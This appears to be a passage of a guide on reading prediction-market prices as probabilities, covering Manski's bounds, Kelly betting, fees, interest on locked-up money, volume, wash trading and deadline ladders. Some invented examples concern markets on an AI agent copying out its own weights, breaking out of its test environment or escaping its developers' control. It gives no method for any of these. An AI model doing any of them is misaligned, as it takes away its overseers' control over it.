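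Suppose 100 such traders have $1 each and Yes costs 20 cents. A dollar buys five Yes contracts, or 1.25 No contracts at 80 cents each. Every Yes needs a matching No, so the market balances with 20 people buying Yes and 80 buying No, which makes 100 contracts on each side. In general, if a share *s* of the traders buy Yes at a price *p*, the market balances when

*s*/*p* = (1 − *s*)/(1 − *p*)

which gives *s* = *p*. The price therefore shows that 20% of the traders put the chance above 20% and the other 80% put it below, but not how far above or below.

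The average belief is lowest if the 80 people who buy No think the event is impossible and the 20 who buy Yes put its probability just above 20%. The average is then 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, or *p*² in general. It is highest if the 80 put the probability just below 20% and the 20 are certain it will happen. The average is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 36%, or 2*p* − *p*².

| Price of Yes | Lowest average belief | Highest average belief |
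|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 20 cents | 4% | 36% |
| 50 cents | 25% | 75% |
| 95 cents | 90.25% | 99.75% |

The range is narrowest in percentage points near 0 and 100%, but for a rare event the ratio of its highest value to its lowest matters more. At a price of 5 cents, the highest possible average is 39 times the lowest.

If richer and poorer traders hold different beliefs, the 20% is a share of the money traded, not of the traders. Manski also shows that the price stays the same if traders move their beliefs part of the way towards it, so we can't tell from the price how much they have learned from one another.

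### When the price is close to the average belief

Few people stake everything they have on a small disagreement with the market. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski with a model of more cautious traders, for whom every doubling of their wealth is worth the same (economists call this log utility). A trader with wealth *y* who believes *q* then buys

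*y*(*q* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

A trader who maximises expected log wealth buys W(q − p)/(p(1 − p)) Yes contracts, where W is the trader's wealth, q is the probability they assign to Yes, and p is the price in dollars of a contract that pays $1. A negative number means buying No. With $100 and a price of 20 cents, someone who believes 30% buys 62.5 Yes contracts for $12.50, and someone who believes 10% buys 62.5 No contracts. Because the size of the bet is proportional to the gap between belief and price, purchases of Yes and No among traders with equal wealth balance exactly when the price equals their average belief.

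The result also assumes that traders ignore their own effect on the price, that their wealth is unrelated to their beliefs, and that the event affects their wealth only through the bet.

When Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried other attitudes to risk, the price usually stayed within about a percentage point of the average belief, as long as beliefs were spread over only 10 points. One of the real cases they examined was the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls found that about 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win. Under 21 combinations of assumptions, the average belief that fitted both figures was between 54% and 59%. They conclude that Manski's is the worst case.

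Price is least reliable as a measure of average belief in the markets that matter most on AI behaviour, because the gap between the two grows when traders disagree widely and when the price is near $0 or $1. Suppose 80% of traders give an agent a 2% chance of copying out its own weights, the other 20% give it a 50% chance, and all have the same wealth. Their average belief is 11.6%, but the price also depends on how much they are willing to risk.

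| Attitude to risk | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, staking everything | 20 cents |
| Log utility | 11.6 cents |
| More cautious | 6.3 cents |

Log-utility traders would risk up to a third of their wealth on a coin toss that could raise it by half, while the more cautious traders would risk only about a fifth. Caution lowers the price here because it shrinks the large Yes bets more than the small No bets. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found signs of this in forecasts of American football games, where low prices tended to be somewhat below the average forecast. When opinion on a question is split, a low price may therefore not be close to the average belief.

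### How wealth changes the weights

Professional gamblers often size their bets by the Kelly rule, which maximises the long-run growth of their money and is the same as betting with log utility. At a price *p*, a bettor who thinks the probability of Yes is *q*, higher than *p*, stakes the fraction (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*) of their wealth on Yes. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock prove in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012) that if everyone follows this rule, the price is the average of the bettors' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

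For example, nine traders with $100 each think an event has a 5% chance of happening, and Ben, who has $675, thinks it has a 40% chance. The price is the average of their beliefs weighted by wealth, (900 × 0.05 + 675 × 0.40)/1,575 = 20%, although none of them believes 20%. The unweighted average is 8.5%.

Weighting by wealth can be an advantage because accurate traders gain money and influence. If the answer is No, Ben's wealth falls to $506 and each of the others' rises to $119. If the traders' beliefs about the next question are the same as before, its price starts at about 16%, and after five No answers the price would be about 7%. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that these transfers follow Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, with each trader's share of the wealth treated as the probability that the trader is right.

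This correction is slow for questions about AI behaviour. Five three-year questions asked one after another would take 15 years to resolve. Someone can also build up a large balance by betting on basketball without knowing anything about AI agents.

Many Kelly bettors stake only a fraction *λ* of what the rule recommends. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is equivalent to staking the full amount on the belief *λq* + (1 − *λ*)*p*, a weighted average of the trader's own probability *q* and the market price *p*. A trader's weight in the price is then *λ* times their wealth, so a confident trader influences the price more than an equally wealthy but doubtful one.

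### Whether the average belief is the right target

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), a blog post about an early draft of Manski's paper, calls his argument "something of a red herring". Supporters of prediction markets claim that prices predict events well, and Manski doesn't show that another way of combining the same information would do better.

An example adapted from Osipov and Osipov's *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (2022) supports this objection. Suppose an agent from exactly one of three companies, A, B or C, caused an incident. Half the traders know that it wasn't B's agent, and the other half know that it wasn't C's. Each trader gives A a 50% chance, so the average belief is 50%, even though their combined knowledge shows that A was responsible. If they understand who knows what, they can work this out from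 one another's trades, and the price should rise towards $1.

The objection answers anyone who dismisses prices because they don't measure average belief. But it doesn't justify saying "traders believe there is a 20% chance", which is how people usually report a price. It also doesn't show that prices are accurate, which has to be checked against outcomes. The result of that check can depend on when the price is taken. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) finds that calibration in sports markets changes as a contract approaches its end.

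### The gap between prices, fees and old quotes

A trader who is confident that a price is wrong still has no reason to trade if trading costs more than the expected profit. The price can therefore stay wrong even when no trader has made a mistake.

In a quiet market, a trader's largest cost is usually the gap between the highest bid and the lowest offer. *Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (Fortnow and Sami, 2012) gives two examples from the former exchange Intrade. In January 2012, the bid and offer on Barack Obama's re-election were 53.3% and 53.9%. On whether Sarah Palin would endorse Mitt Romney, they were 15.1% and 99.0%. The midpoint of the second pair is 57%, but a trader who put the probability anywhere between 16% and 98% would have had no reason to accept either price.

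Fees widen the gap a little. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* puts Kalshi's average fee at about 1.2 to 1.3 cents a contract, using the published formula, which charges most near 50 cents. Polymarket charges only the trader who accepts an existing offer. Its fee per contract is a set rate multiplied by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the price in dollars. For technology contracts, the rate was 0.04 in one version of the fee table, which announced changes for 20 November 2026, and 0.05 in another. At either rate, the fee adds at most about a quarter of a cent to the cost of a 5-cent Yes contract.

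A flat fee matters more for unlikely events. InGame (2026), a trade publication, reports that Robinhood charges 2 cents a contract. With that fee, someone who buys Yes at 5 cents needs a chance of at least 7% to break even. For someone who buys No at 95 cents, the fee takes 2 of the 5 cents they hoped to gain.

Prices can also be out of date. *Topological Compression of Prediction Market Belief States for Event Forecasting* (Jerfy, 2026) defines a stale price as one that has not moved despite public news that should plausibly change it. Suppose an AI contract last traded at 12 cents, a company then published an incident report, and the only current offers are to buy at 10 cents and sell at 45. A site that displays the last trade still shows 12%, but the current offers are compatible with any belief between 10% and 45%.

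### Money locked up until resolution

Suppose everyone is certain that an event will not happen in the next three years, and No costs 95 cents. Buying No earns 5 cents on 95, or 5.3% in total. Over three years, this is (1/0.95)^(1/3) − 1, or about 1.7% a year. Anyone who can earn 4% a year elsewhere won't buy No, so Yes can stay at 5 cents even though nobody thinks the event is possible.

At 4% a year, a guaranteed dollar in three years is worth 1/1.04³, or 88.9 cents, today. A person who wants that return won't pay more than 88.9 cents for No, so Yes could trade as high as 11.1 cents even if the event is impossible. The limit falls to 7.5 cents with two years left and 3.8 cents with one. If the price fell with it, traders would seem to be growing more sceptical even though nobody's belief had changed.

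*When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) describes a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025. No traded at around 96 cents for months, which, taken literally, implies a 4% chance of the Second Coming. A buyer of No could earn about 4.2%, but only by leaving the money on the exchange for most of the year.

To measure this effect, they studied Polymarket contracts on which one side had stayed at 90 cents or more for at least a week without a large reversal afterwards. They treated the highest prices at each length of time before settlement as the price of an almost certain dollar, and calculated the return buyers required. It averaged between 3.1% and 6.9% a year, depending on how they drew the line. Among contracts at 90 cents or more, underpricing grew by about 1.7 cents for each extra 100 days before settlement. Adjusting for the required return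 removed 48% to 88% of that increase.

The required return is probably somewhat overstated, because traders may have had real doubts about some of these contracts. Even so, locked-up money seems to explain much of what would otherwise look like poor forecasting.

The effect is smaller on some Polymarket questions with several mutually exclusive answers. Suppose one of these questions covers eight competing companies, and seven have practically lost. Someone who holds one No contract on each of the seven can exchange the set for $6 in cash and one Yes contract on the remaining company, so only about one dollar in seven stays tied up until the question resolves. If a certain No would normally trade at 96 cents, Gebele and Matthes calculate that this exchange should raise its price to 1 − 0.04/7, or 99.4 cents. Low prices are therefore easier to trust on "Which company will lead?" than on "Will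 an agent ever do this?"

### Which venues pay interest

Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on both cash and open positions to eligible users in the United States who keep an average balance of at least $250. The rate is variable and was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced it.

Polymarket pays 4.00% only on listed events. A March 2026 copy of the list includes elections, the survival of several political leaders and a Russia–Ukraine ceasefire, but no question about AI. Polymarket planned to replace the scheme later that year, so the list may have changed. Under the scheme, a trader could earn 4% with little risk by holding equal amounts of Yes and No on an eligible event. Gebele and Matthes suggest that traders could therefore demand a higher return on contracts outside the scheme, but don't yet see this clearly in the data.

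The table repeats the three-year calculation for both venues, leaving out fees and assuming that the interest rate stays constant.

| | Polymarket AI contract without rewards | Kalshi contract at 3.50% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual return on a certain No at 95 cents | 1.7% | About 5.1% |
| Highest price of Yes on an impossible event, if traders want 4% | 11.1 cents | 1.4 cents |

Because Kalshi pays interest on open positions, buying No there on an event that is certain not to happen earns more than investing the money elsewhere at 4%. Traders therefore have a reason to push Yes down until it costs little more than a cent. A 5% price on a distant event is thus stronger evidence on Kalshi than on Polymarket that traders think the event might happen. In Gebele and Matthes's comparison, prices of near-certain outcomes do stay closer to $1 on Kalshi, but the exchanges also differ in their users, fees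 and rules, so interest may be only part of the reason.

This problem affects AI questions more than most. A question about whether agents will escape their developers' control may run for years, whereas a sports match ends within hours. Many of the events that AI questions ask about are also unlikely, and an error of 5 cents matters far more at a price of 5 cents than at 50.

### When the event changes what a dollar is worth

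Some people argue that markets must underestimate the probability of dramatic AI events, because the payout would be worth less if those events happened. A winning contract would be worthless if an AI system killed everyone, and an extra dollar would matter less if AI made everyone rich.

Let *m* be the value of a dollar to a trader if the event happens, compared with its value if it doesn't. Someone who believes *q* gains 1 − *p* dollars on a Yes contract if the event happens and loses *p* if it doesn't. A small purchase is just worth making when *qm*(1 − *p*) = (1 − *q*)*p*, which gives

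*p* = *qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

*Toward Black Scholes for Prediction Markets* (2025) accordingly reads prices as "risk-neutral" probabilities, a term from finance for probabilities that already include this weighting. Only when *m* is 1 does the price equal the trader's belief. For a belief of 10%, the formula gives these prices:

| Value of a dollar if the event happens (*m*) | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
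| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1.1 cents |
| 0.5 | 5.3 cents |
| 0.9 | 9.1 cents |
| 1 | 10 cents |
| 1.25 | 12.2 cents |
| 2 | 18.2 cents |

The argument holds for extinction. Nobody could collect the payout, so the only reason to buy Yes is to sell it to someone else after a scare, and the price carries almost no information about the danger. The argument also partly applies to an economic boom. A trader with log utility whose wealth would double has an *m* of 0.5, and would pay only 5.3 cents for a 10% chance.

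The effect reverses for an event that harms people but leaves the financial system intact. Jerfy gives the example of a bitcoin owner who hedges by buying a contract that pays if bitcoin falls. Similarly, a company that would lose a fifth of its wealth if an agent stole customer data could buy Yes as insurance. With log utility, its *m* is 1/0.8 = 1.25, so it would pay up to 12.2 cents for a 10% chance. Whether this moves the market price depends on who else is trading. Traders unaffected by the theft can sell the company its insurance and bring the price back towards 10 cents. A boom or collapse of the whole economy affects everyone, so there would be no unaffected traders to correct the price.

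For most AI contracts traded today, *m* is close to 1. An agent filing a small claim or a company topping a leaderboard doesn't change what most traders can buy with a dollar. Even an *m* of 0.9 would lower a 10% price by less than a point. The argument therefore gives little reason to dismiss a low price on an ordinary milestone, though it is a good reason to distrust markets on catastrophe or a transformed economy.

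### From a quoted price to a range

A reader can turn a quote into a range of beliefs that would give an outsider no reason to trade.

1. Find what it costs to buy Yes and to buy No at this moment. Ignore the displayed percentage, which may be a midpoint or an old trade.
2. Add the fee to each cost.
3. Estimate how many years the money will be locked up. Multiply each cost by (1 + *r*)^years, where *r* is the return available elsewhere minus any interest the venue pays.
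4. The adjusted cost of Yes is the top of the range. One minus the adjusted cost of No is the bottom, or zero if the result is negative.
5. Look for news since the offers were posted, and ask whether the event would change what a dollar is worth. If *m* could be far from 1, don't infer a probability from the price.
6. To say something about the traders' average belief, compare the midpoint with Manski's bounds, and treat them as the worst case.

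In early November 2026, Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's stock-market valuation displayed 66% for the range from $1.50 to $1.75 trillion. The conversion to a probability assumes a fee rate of 0.04 and a year's wait at 4%, since nobody knew when the company would list its shares.

| Stage | Cost of Yes | Cost of No | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted prices | 68.3 cents | 37.3 cents | 62.7–68.3% |
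| With fees | 69.2 cents | 38.2 cents | 61.8–69.2% |
| With a year's wait | 71.9 cents | 39.8 cents | 60.2–71.9% |

Someone with no position who put the probability anywhere from 60% to 72% had no reason to trade, so "between 60% and 72%" is a fairer report than "66%". A fee rate of 0.05 would widen the range by only about half a point. The payout has little effect on what a dollar is worth to most traders, although Anthropic's employees and investors may have had reasons to hedge. Manski's bounds allow an average belief from 43% to 88%, but at a price this far from $0 and $1, the true average was probably much closer to 66%.

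The same steps give a very different result for an unlikely event that may be years away. Suppose a Polymarket contract on whether an agent will copy out its own weights within three years offers Yes at 6 cents and No at 96 cents, so the site displays 5%. After adding fees and three years of forgone interest at 4% a year, Yes costs the equivalent of 7.0 cents and No costs more than $1. The prices are therefore consistent with any probability from 0% to 7%, and a journalist could fairly write "no more than about 7%" but not "5%".

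## Reading volume and the spread of forecasts

Exchanges print a volume figure beside almost every price. A large figure can't show that many informed people stand behind the price, because volume counts trades rather than people. Yet in early November 2026, Polymarket claimed on its page about Anthropic's stock-market valuation that $319,400 of trading helped keep the odds "informed by a deep pool of market participants".

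### Four figures that people confuse

Volume is the total amount traded since the market opened, and the trader count is the number of accounts that made those trades. Open interest is the money still at stake, $1 for every pair of Yes and No contracts that traders hold. Depth is how much money it would take now to move the price by a given amount.

Three trades at a Yes price of 40 cents show how volume and open interest can diverge:

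| Trade | Volume so far | Money still at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Ana buys 100 Yes for $40, and Ben buys 100 No for $60 | 100 contracts | $100 |
| Ana sells her Yes contracts to Cara | 200 contracts | $100 |
| Cara sells her Yes and Ben his No, and the exchange cancels the pairs | 300 contracts | $0 |

The market now has three traders and 300 contracts of volume, but nobody stands to gain or lose money on the answer. Its depth could be large or small, because depth depends only on the offers waiting in the order book.

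| Figure | What it helps a reader judge | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | How much interest the question has attracted | One person can trade the same money many times |
| Number of traders | The most people who could have contributed | One person can hold several accounts, and most traders may have left |
| Open interest | How much holders could still win or lose | At extreme prices, one side has put up nearly all of it |
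| Depth | What it would cost to distort the price today | Market makers can withdraw their offers within seconds |

*Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted* (Slivkoff, 2025) distinguishes notional volume, the number of contracts traded, from cash-flow volume, the dollars that changed hands. A thousand contracts traded at 5 cents each count as $1,000 of notional volume but $50 of cash-flow volume. Slivkoff also found that most public dashboards counted each Polymarket trade twice, once for each side, so a $4.13 sale appeared as $8.26. He works for Paradigm, an investor in Kalshi, but he says several dashboards are correcting their figures. According to the Chinese-language financial site Anue, Polymarket replied that its own website counts each trade once, at notional value.

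Reported trading volume can halve under a different definition. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, found $60.9 billion in raw trade records up to April 2026, but only $28.6 billion after removing entries created by the exchange's own routing addresses. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective counted $54.4 billion over a similar period, so its total may include double counting or value each contract at $1.

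### What the Moltbook totals show

Struct lists 9,011 transactions, $663,000 in volume and 1,372 traders for the Moltbook lawsuit contract. That is an average of about $74 per transaction. The average trader made between six and seven transactions, totalling about $483.

These averages probably describe hardly anyone. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that the 0.2% of users in Kalshi's election markets who made more than 5,000 trades each accounted for 78.7% of the volume. If the Moltbook market had been equally concentrated, three accounts would have traded about $520,000 between them and the others about $100 each. The totals are consistent with that, but nobody has shown that it happened.

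A market's lifetime count of traders can also be far larger than the number whose trades set today's price. *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book* (2016) examines contracts on the 2016 Iowa caucus at PredictIt, a US exchange for political bets. In all, 4,452 people traded these contracts, but on an average day only 8 to 31 people traded each leading candidate's contract.

One of the last Moltbook trades shows how volume can grow with almost no new information. Someone bought 3,337 Yes shares at 99.9 cents, a purchase about 45 times the size of the average transaction. Eight neighbouring trades in Struct's list add up exactly to that purchase. In one, a holder sold 52 Yes shares. In the other seven, people bought No for a total of $3.70, yet the purchase added thousands of dollars to the volume. The price could rise by only another tenth of a cent, so the purchase could give other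 traders very little information. By comparison, $22 can move the price from 50% to 60% in an automated market with *b* = 100.

The same trade added about $3,285 to the open interest. When a price is close to 0 or $1, the amount the smaller side has paid is a better measure of disagreement. For readers who can download the trades, it also helps to check how much of the volume dates from when the price was between, say, 10 and 90 cents.

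### Whether busier markets are more accurate

A market's volume depends heavily on its subject. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous, 2026) predicts the eventual trading volume of 802,863 Polymarket markets from information available when they were listed. The model explained about 75% of the variation in volume (on a logarithmic scale), and topic was the most useful predictor. Its predictions were much worse when it was trained on past quarters and tested on later ones, so the pattern isn't stable. Still, high volume can just mean that the exchange listed a popular subject.

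In *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets*, Mancino, Sevim and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether markets with more attention are more accurate. They took Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets by volume and gave each an attention score based on its volume, transactions and traders. For the 679 with a usable price and outcome, they checked whether the price a week before resolution was within 25 points of the result. The price was that close in 152 of the 171 markets with the most attention (89%) and in 363 of the other 508 (71%).

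This is weak evidence that busy markets forecast better, because the test counts every price between 25% and 75% as a miss, whatever happens. Donald Trump's contract stood at 66.7% a week before he won the 2024 election, so it failed the test, even though 67% may have been an excellent forecast. The busy markets may have passed more often because more of them had an obvious favourite. Even the quieter group had an average volume of nearly $6 million, about nine times the Moltbook total.

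Heavy trading did not prevent large errors. Nineteen of the busiest contracts missed, and they accounted for 22% of the money in the sample, mostly because of the 2024 presidential election. Another of the nineteen, on whether Iran's supreme leader Ali Khamenei would be out by 28 February, stood at 1.9% a week before it resolved Yes. Mancino and colleagues argue that these events would have been hard for anyone to predict.

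Qin and Yang found no significant link between the number of trades and the Brier score across 1,019 markets. Markets with higher trading costs had smaller errors, with each extra cent of estimated cost associated with a Brier score about 0.04 lower. They attribute this to expensive niche markets putting off casual bettors and leaving the pricing to specialists. However, they did not observe who the specialists were, and easier questions could produce the same pattern, so the finding is not a reason to prefer a wide gap between bid and ask.

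Who trades may matter more than how many people trade. In the Kalshi election data, people who traded only once lost 56% of what they staked, while those with more than 5,000 trades earned 1.5%. A few skilled accounts can therefore keep a price accurate even when most traders forecast poorly. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* finds that large trades on Kalshi's political contracts were associated with prices that were too close to 50%, given the outcomes. The effect on Polymarket was smaller and less certain.

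None of these studies reports separate results for AI. When a question about how an AI system behaves has very low volume, traders may not have tested the price. High volume is weaker evidence that they have. Recent trading is more informative than the lifetime total. When Rasooly and Rozzi pushed prices on 817 Manifold markets, recent trading was the feature most clearly linked to the prices' recovery.

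### Trades made with oneself

In wash trading, one person or a group trades back and forth between accounts without taking on any real risk. Suppose Ana owns two accounts and passes 1,000 Yes shares between them 50 times at 40 cents. She creates volume of 50,000 contracts, or $20,000 in cash flow, and ends with the shares she started with. The trades would cost her nothing if the exchange charged no fee, and $480 at Polymarket's later rate of 0.04 for technology contracts.

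Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for wash trading on Polymarket in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*. They first scored each account on how consistently it closed its positions before resolution. Honest traders and market makers also do this, so the researchers adjusted each account's score towards those of the accounts it traded with, repeating the adjustment until the scores stabilised. Accounts that kept high scores had traded mostly with other high-scoring accounts.

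Nearly 25% of Polymarket's volume up to October 2025 looked like wash trading by this method. The share peaked at almost 60% in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025, and rose again to about 20% that October. It also varied by subject, from 45% in sports to 12% in politics and 3% in cryptocurrency. These are estimates, since nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to check them against. Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, separately estimated that wash trading made up about a third of the volume in the 2024 presidential market.

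Wash traders are probably trying to earn a reward rather than move the price. Polymarket's users had long expected it to give active traders a new cryptocurrency token, and the company confirmed in October 2025 that it would. Polymarket also ranks markets on its home page by trading volume over the past 24 hours, so wash trading can attract attention to a contract.

Qin and Yang report less wash trading, with a typical share of zero in every category, but they count only trades that form closed loops of up to five steps. Sirolly and colleagues tested a published closed-loop method and found that it missed much of the volume they had flagged, because a chain of accounts doesn't have to return to its starting point.

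Nobody has published an estimate of wash trading in the Moltbook contract. The contract traded after the token announcement and before Polymarket extended fees to most subjects in March 2026, so wash trading was free and potentially rewarding. Its $663,000 volume is therefore best read as an upper limit on real trading.

### Three things called a confidence distribution

The same phrase, "confidence distribution", can describe one person's uncertainty, the disagreement within a group, or a set of market prices.

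A single person can spread 100% over possible dates or values, as Metaculus members do for questions such as when an event will happen. If Ana gives 10% to next year, 30% to the year after and 60% to later or never, the spread shows how unsure she is about the timing.

A group can also give a range of answers to one yes-or-no question. The forecasting team Sentinel put the chance that the United States would place more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026 at "39% (20% to 55%)". The range in brackets apparently shows how far its forecasters disagreed. In the same forecast, Sentinel estimated that, if the troops went in, the United States would end hostilities on 12 August 2026, with an 80% interval from May 2026 to June 2030. Such 80% intervals should contain the true date four times in five. The "20% to 55%" range can't be checked this way, because the outcome is a yes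 or no rather than a percentage.

A set of contracts on different dates or values implies a probability distribution, but it may not match any trader's beliefs, because one trader may have set the price for 2027 and another the price for 2028.

Answers to survey questions about other people's opinions can be mistaken for probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its AI panel what percentage of panelists would eventually judge that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid by the end of 2030. The institute first reported the answers as the chances of those outcomes, then revised the report after readers objected. A panelist who is certain that 30% of colleagues will choose "rapid" should answer 30%, even if she thinks there is no chance that most of them will.

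### Two camps behind a 50% consensus

Suppose two groups of ten people forecast whether an agent will break out of its test environment. In the first group, everyone says 50%. In the second, five say 5% and five say 95%. Both groups have an average and a median of 50%.

One new forecast can show the difference between the two groups. If an eleventh person joins the divided group and says 95%, the median rises to 95% but the average only to 54%. The same forecast added to the united group leaves its median at 50%.

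The divided group may also be more useful to an organiser. People who say 5% and people who say 95% probably disagree about something specific that someone may be able to check, such as whether the agent can get past the last barrier. The united group may simply know nothing. An organiser should therefore publish every individual answer, or at least a chart of them, beside the median.

A price of 50 cents doesn't show the difference either, but volume can hint at it. If all ten believe 50%, none of them has a reason to trade. If each member of the divided group has $100 and bets by the log-utility rule, the five optimists buy 180 Yes contracts each, and the five pessimists buy the same number of No contracts. Their strong disagreement produces a volume of 900 contracts.

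### Turning a deadline ladder into intervals

A deadline ladder is a set of contracts on the same event with successive deadlines. Each price covers everything up to its deadline, so subtracting the previous price gives the chance for the period in between. Take some invented prices for an agent copying out its own weights:

| Deadline | Price of Yes | Chance in that year | Chance in that year if it hasn't happened before |
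|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 10% | 10 points | 10% |
| End of 2028 | 22% | 12 points | 13% (12/90) |
| End of 2029 | 40% | 18 points | 23% (18/78) |
| Later or never | | 60 points | |

The total is still below 50% at the last deadline, so the median date lies after 2029 or doesn't exist. A journalist who reports that "traders expect it in 2029" because that year has the most percentage points overlooks the 60% probability that it happens later or never. The prices of distant deadlines may also be a little too high because traders dislike locking up their money, which would exaggerate the probabilities for the later intervals.

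An event that happens by the end of 2027 has also happened by the end of 2028, so its probability can't be lower for the later deadline. Suppose the 2028 contract fell to 8 cents while the 2027 contract stayed at 10. The implied chance of the event first happening during 2028 would be minus 2 percentage points, which is impossible. A trader could buy Yes for 2028 at 8 cents and No for 2027 at 90 cents, paying 98 cents for a pair that returns $2 if the event first happens during 2028 and $1 otherwise.

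A reader should compare the offers and the rules before assuming that traders have made a mistake. Displayed midpoints can be out of order even when there is no trade that would profit from the discrepancy, for instance if Yes for 2028 costs 11 cents and No for 2027 costs 93, a total of 104 cents. The 2028 contract may also require confirmation that the 2027 contract doesn't.

Old prices can distort a ladder even when they remain in order. If an incident pushes the 2027 price to 20% and nobody trades the other contracts, the intervals become 20, 2 and 18 points. The chance for 2028 appears to fall from 12 points to 2, but traders probably just haven't traded that contract yet. On Metaculus, members can answer some deadlines in a group and skip others, so the medians for neighbouring deadlines may come from different people.

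### Making several outcomes add up to 100%

When exactly one of several outcomes must happen, their probabilities should sum to 100%. Market prices rarely do. To normalise them, divide each price by the total. Polymarket's contract on Anthropic's valuation has eight outcomes, one of which is that the company won't list its shares by the end of 2027. In early November 2026, the figures were:

| Valuation | Cost of Yes | Midpoint | Normalised midpoint |
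|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 trillion | 2.4¢ | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| $1.25–1.50 trillion | 7.8¢ | 6.45% | 6.4% |
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 68.3¢ | 65.5% | 64.9% |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 21.0¢ | 18.0% | 17.8% |
| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 11.1¢ | 7.15% | 7.1% |
| $2.25–2.50 trillion | 0.6¢ | 0.45% | 0.4% |
| $2.50 trillion or more | 0.3¢ | 0.25% | 0.2% |
| No listing by 31 December 2027 | 2.5¢ | 1.6% | 1.6% |
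| Total | 114.0¢ | 100.9% | 99.9%, because of rounding |

The midpoints need almost no adjustment. Normalising the costs of buying Yes instead would cut the favourite from 68% to 60%, because the wide gaps between bid and ask on the less likely outcomes inflate the total. Midpoints are usually the better starting point, unless a gap is so wide that its midpoint means little.

The $319,365 volume was spread across all eight outcomes. Traders had put only $67,976 on the favourite but $127,216 on the next range up.

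Normalising prices gives a false answer if the list of outcomes is incomplete. On Kalshi's LiveBench market, for example, scaling the nine prices to 100% would hide the 9.5% chance that experts gave to a company without a contract. Before normalising, a reader should look for an "other" or "none" outcome and check that no two outcomes can both happen.

Deliberately leaving out the "no listing" contract changes the question to what Anthropic's valuation will be if it lists its shares by the end of 2027. The other seven midpoints sum to 99.3%, and the favourite's share of that total is 66%. On the same condition, there is an 8% chance of a valuation below $1.50 trillion and a 74% chance of one below $1.75 trillion. If the probability is spread evenly within the favourite's range, the median valuation is about $1.66 trillion.

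### Medians that depend on a condition

Readers can easily mistake a conditional median for an ordinary forecast. In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gave 2050 as the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that outperforms nearly all professionals at non-physical work. That median applies only if most panelists agree before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert thought 80% likely.

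The conditional median is 2050, so the chance of AGI by then is roughly 0.80 × 0.50, or 40%, and "Experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates the result. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.50/0.80), which happens after 2050.

The 40% is rough because the two medians may come from different experts. Suppose a panel has three members:

| Expert | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Chance it comes by 2050, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
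|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 30% | 28.5% |
| Ben | 80% | 65% | 52% |
| Cara | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median of the experts' own overall chances is 28.5%. The institute could avoid this discrepancy by multiplying each expert's answers before taking the median.

Multiplication is enough here because AGI that arrives by 2050 also arrives before 2100. For other conditions, readers also need the probability of the event if the condition fails. Sentinel's "median of medians" for superintelligence (AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task) is 2039, assuming that no government or company slows development and no catastrophe intervenes. Superintelligence could still arrive after a slowdown. If the condition has a 60% chance of holding, and the chance of superintelligence by 2039 is 20% when it doesn't,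 the overall chance is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.20, or 38%. The 60% and 20% are invented, and readers would need real estimates of both to turn the 2039 median into an overall probability.

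## How forecasts about AI have turned out

A probability is easier to trust if the people behind it have often been right before. Forecasters have answered questions about AI for years, but published records seldom separate questions about how AI systems behave from questions about what companies do or how models perform on tests. The same record can also look good or poor depending on the scoring method.

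### How to check a track record

Anyone checking a forecasting record must first choose which questions to count, and should do so by a rule set before looking at the answers. Metaculus' score on AI depended on this choice. One outside analysis gave its community prediction a Brier score of 0.237 on yes-or-no questions about AI, barely better than the 0.25 anyone gets by always answering 50%. Metaculus replied that the analysis covered only a small part of its AI questions, and that all 64 resolved ones together scored 0.207.

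A site's score also depends on when the forecast is taken. Forecasts usually improve as the answer becomes obvious, so a site looks more accurate if it scores only the last one. On Metaculus' track-record page, questions resolved by mid-March 2023 scored about 0.092 at resolution but 0.126 on average over the time they were open (lower is better). Asterisk's essayist avoided this problem by using prices from 7, 30 and 90 days before each market settled.

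Comparing forecasts a fixed time before settlement can be misleading when questions can settle early. Suppose many questions ask whether an agent will steal data within a year, and the forecasts are perfectly calibrated at 20% at the start, 11% halfway through and 2% with a month left. Questions that end in No settle at the deadline, so their forecasts 30 days earlier were 2%, while questions that end in Yes settle on the day of the theft, so their forecasts 30 days earlier could have been anything from 2% to 20%. Every question that stood at 10% 30 days before settlement would therefore have ended in Yes, making the forecasts look far too low. Most questions about AI behaviour can settle early in this way, so counting forward from the opening date or back from the original deadline is safer.

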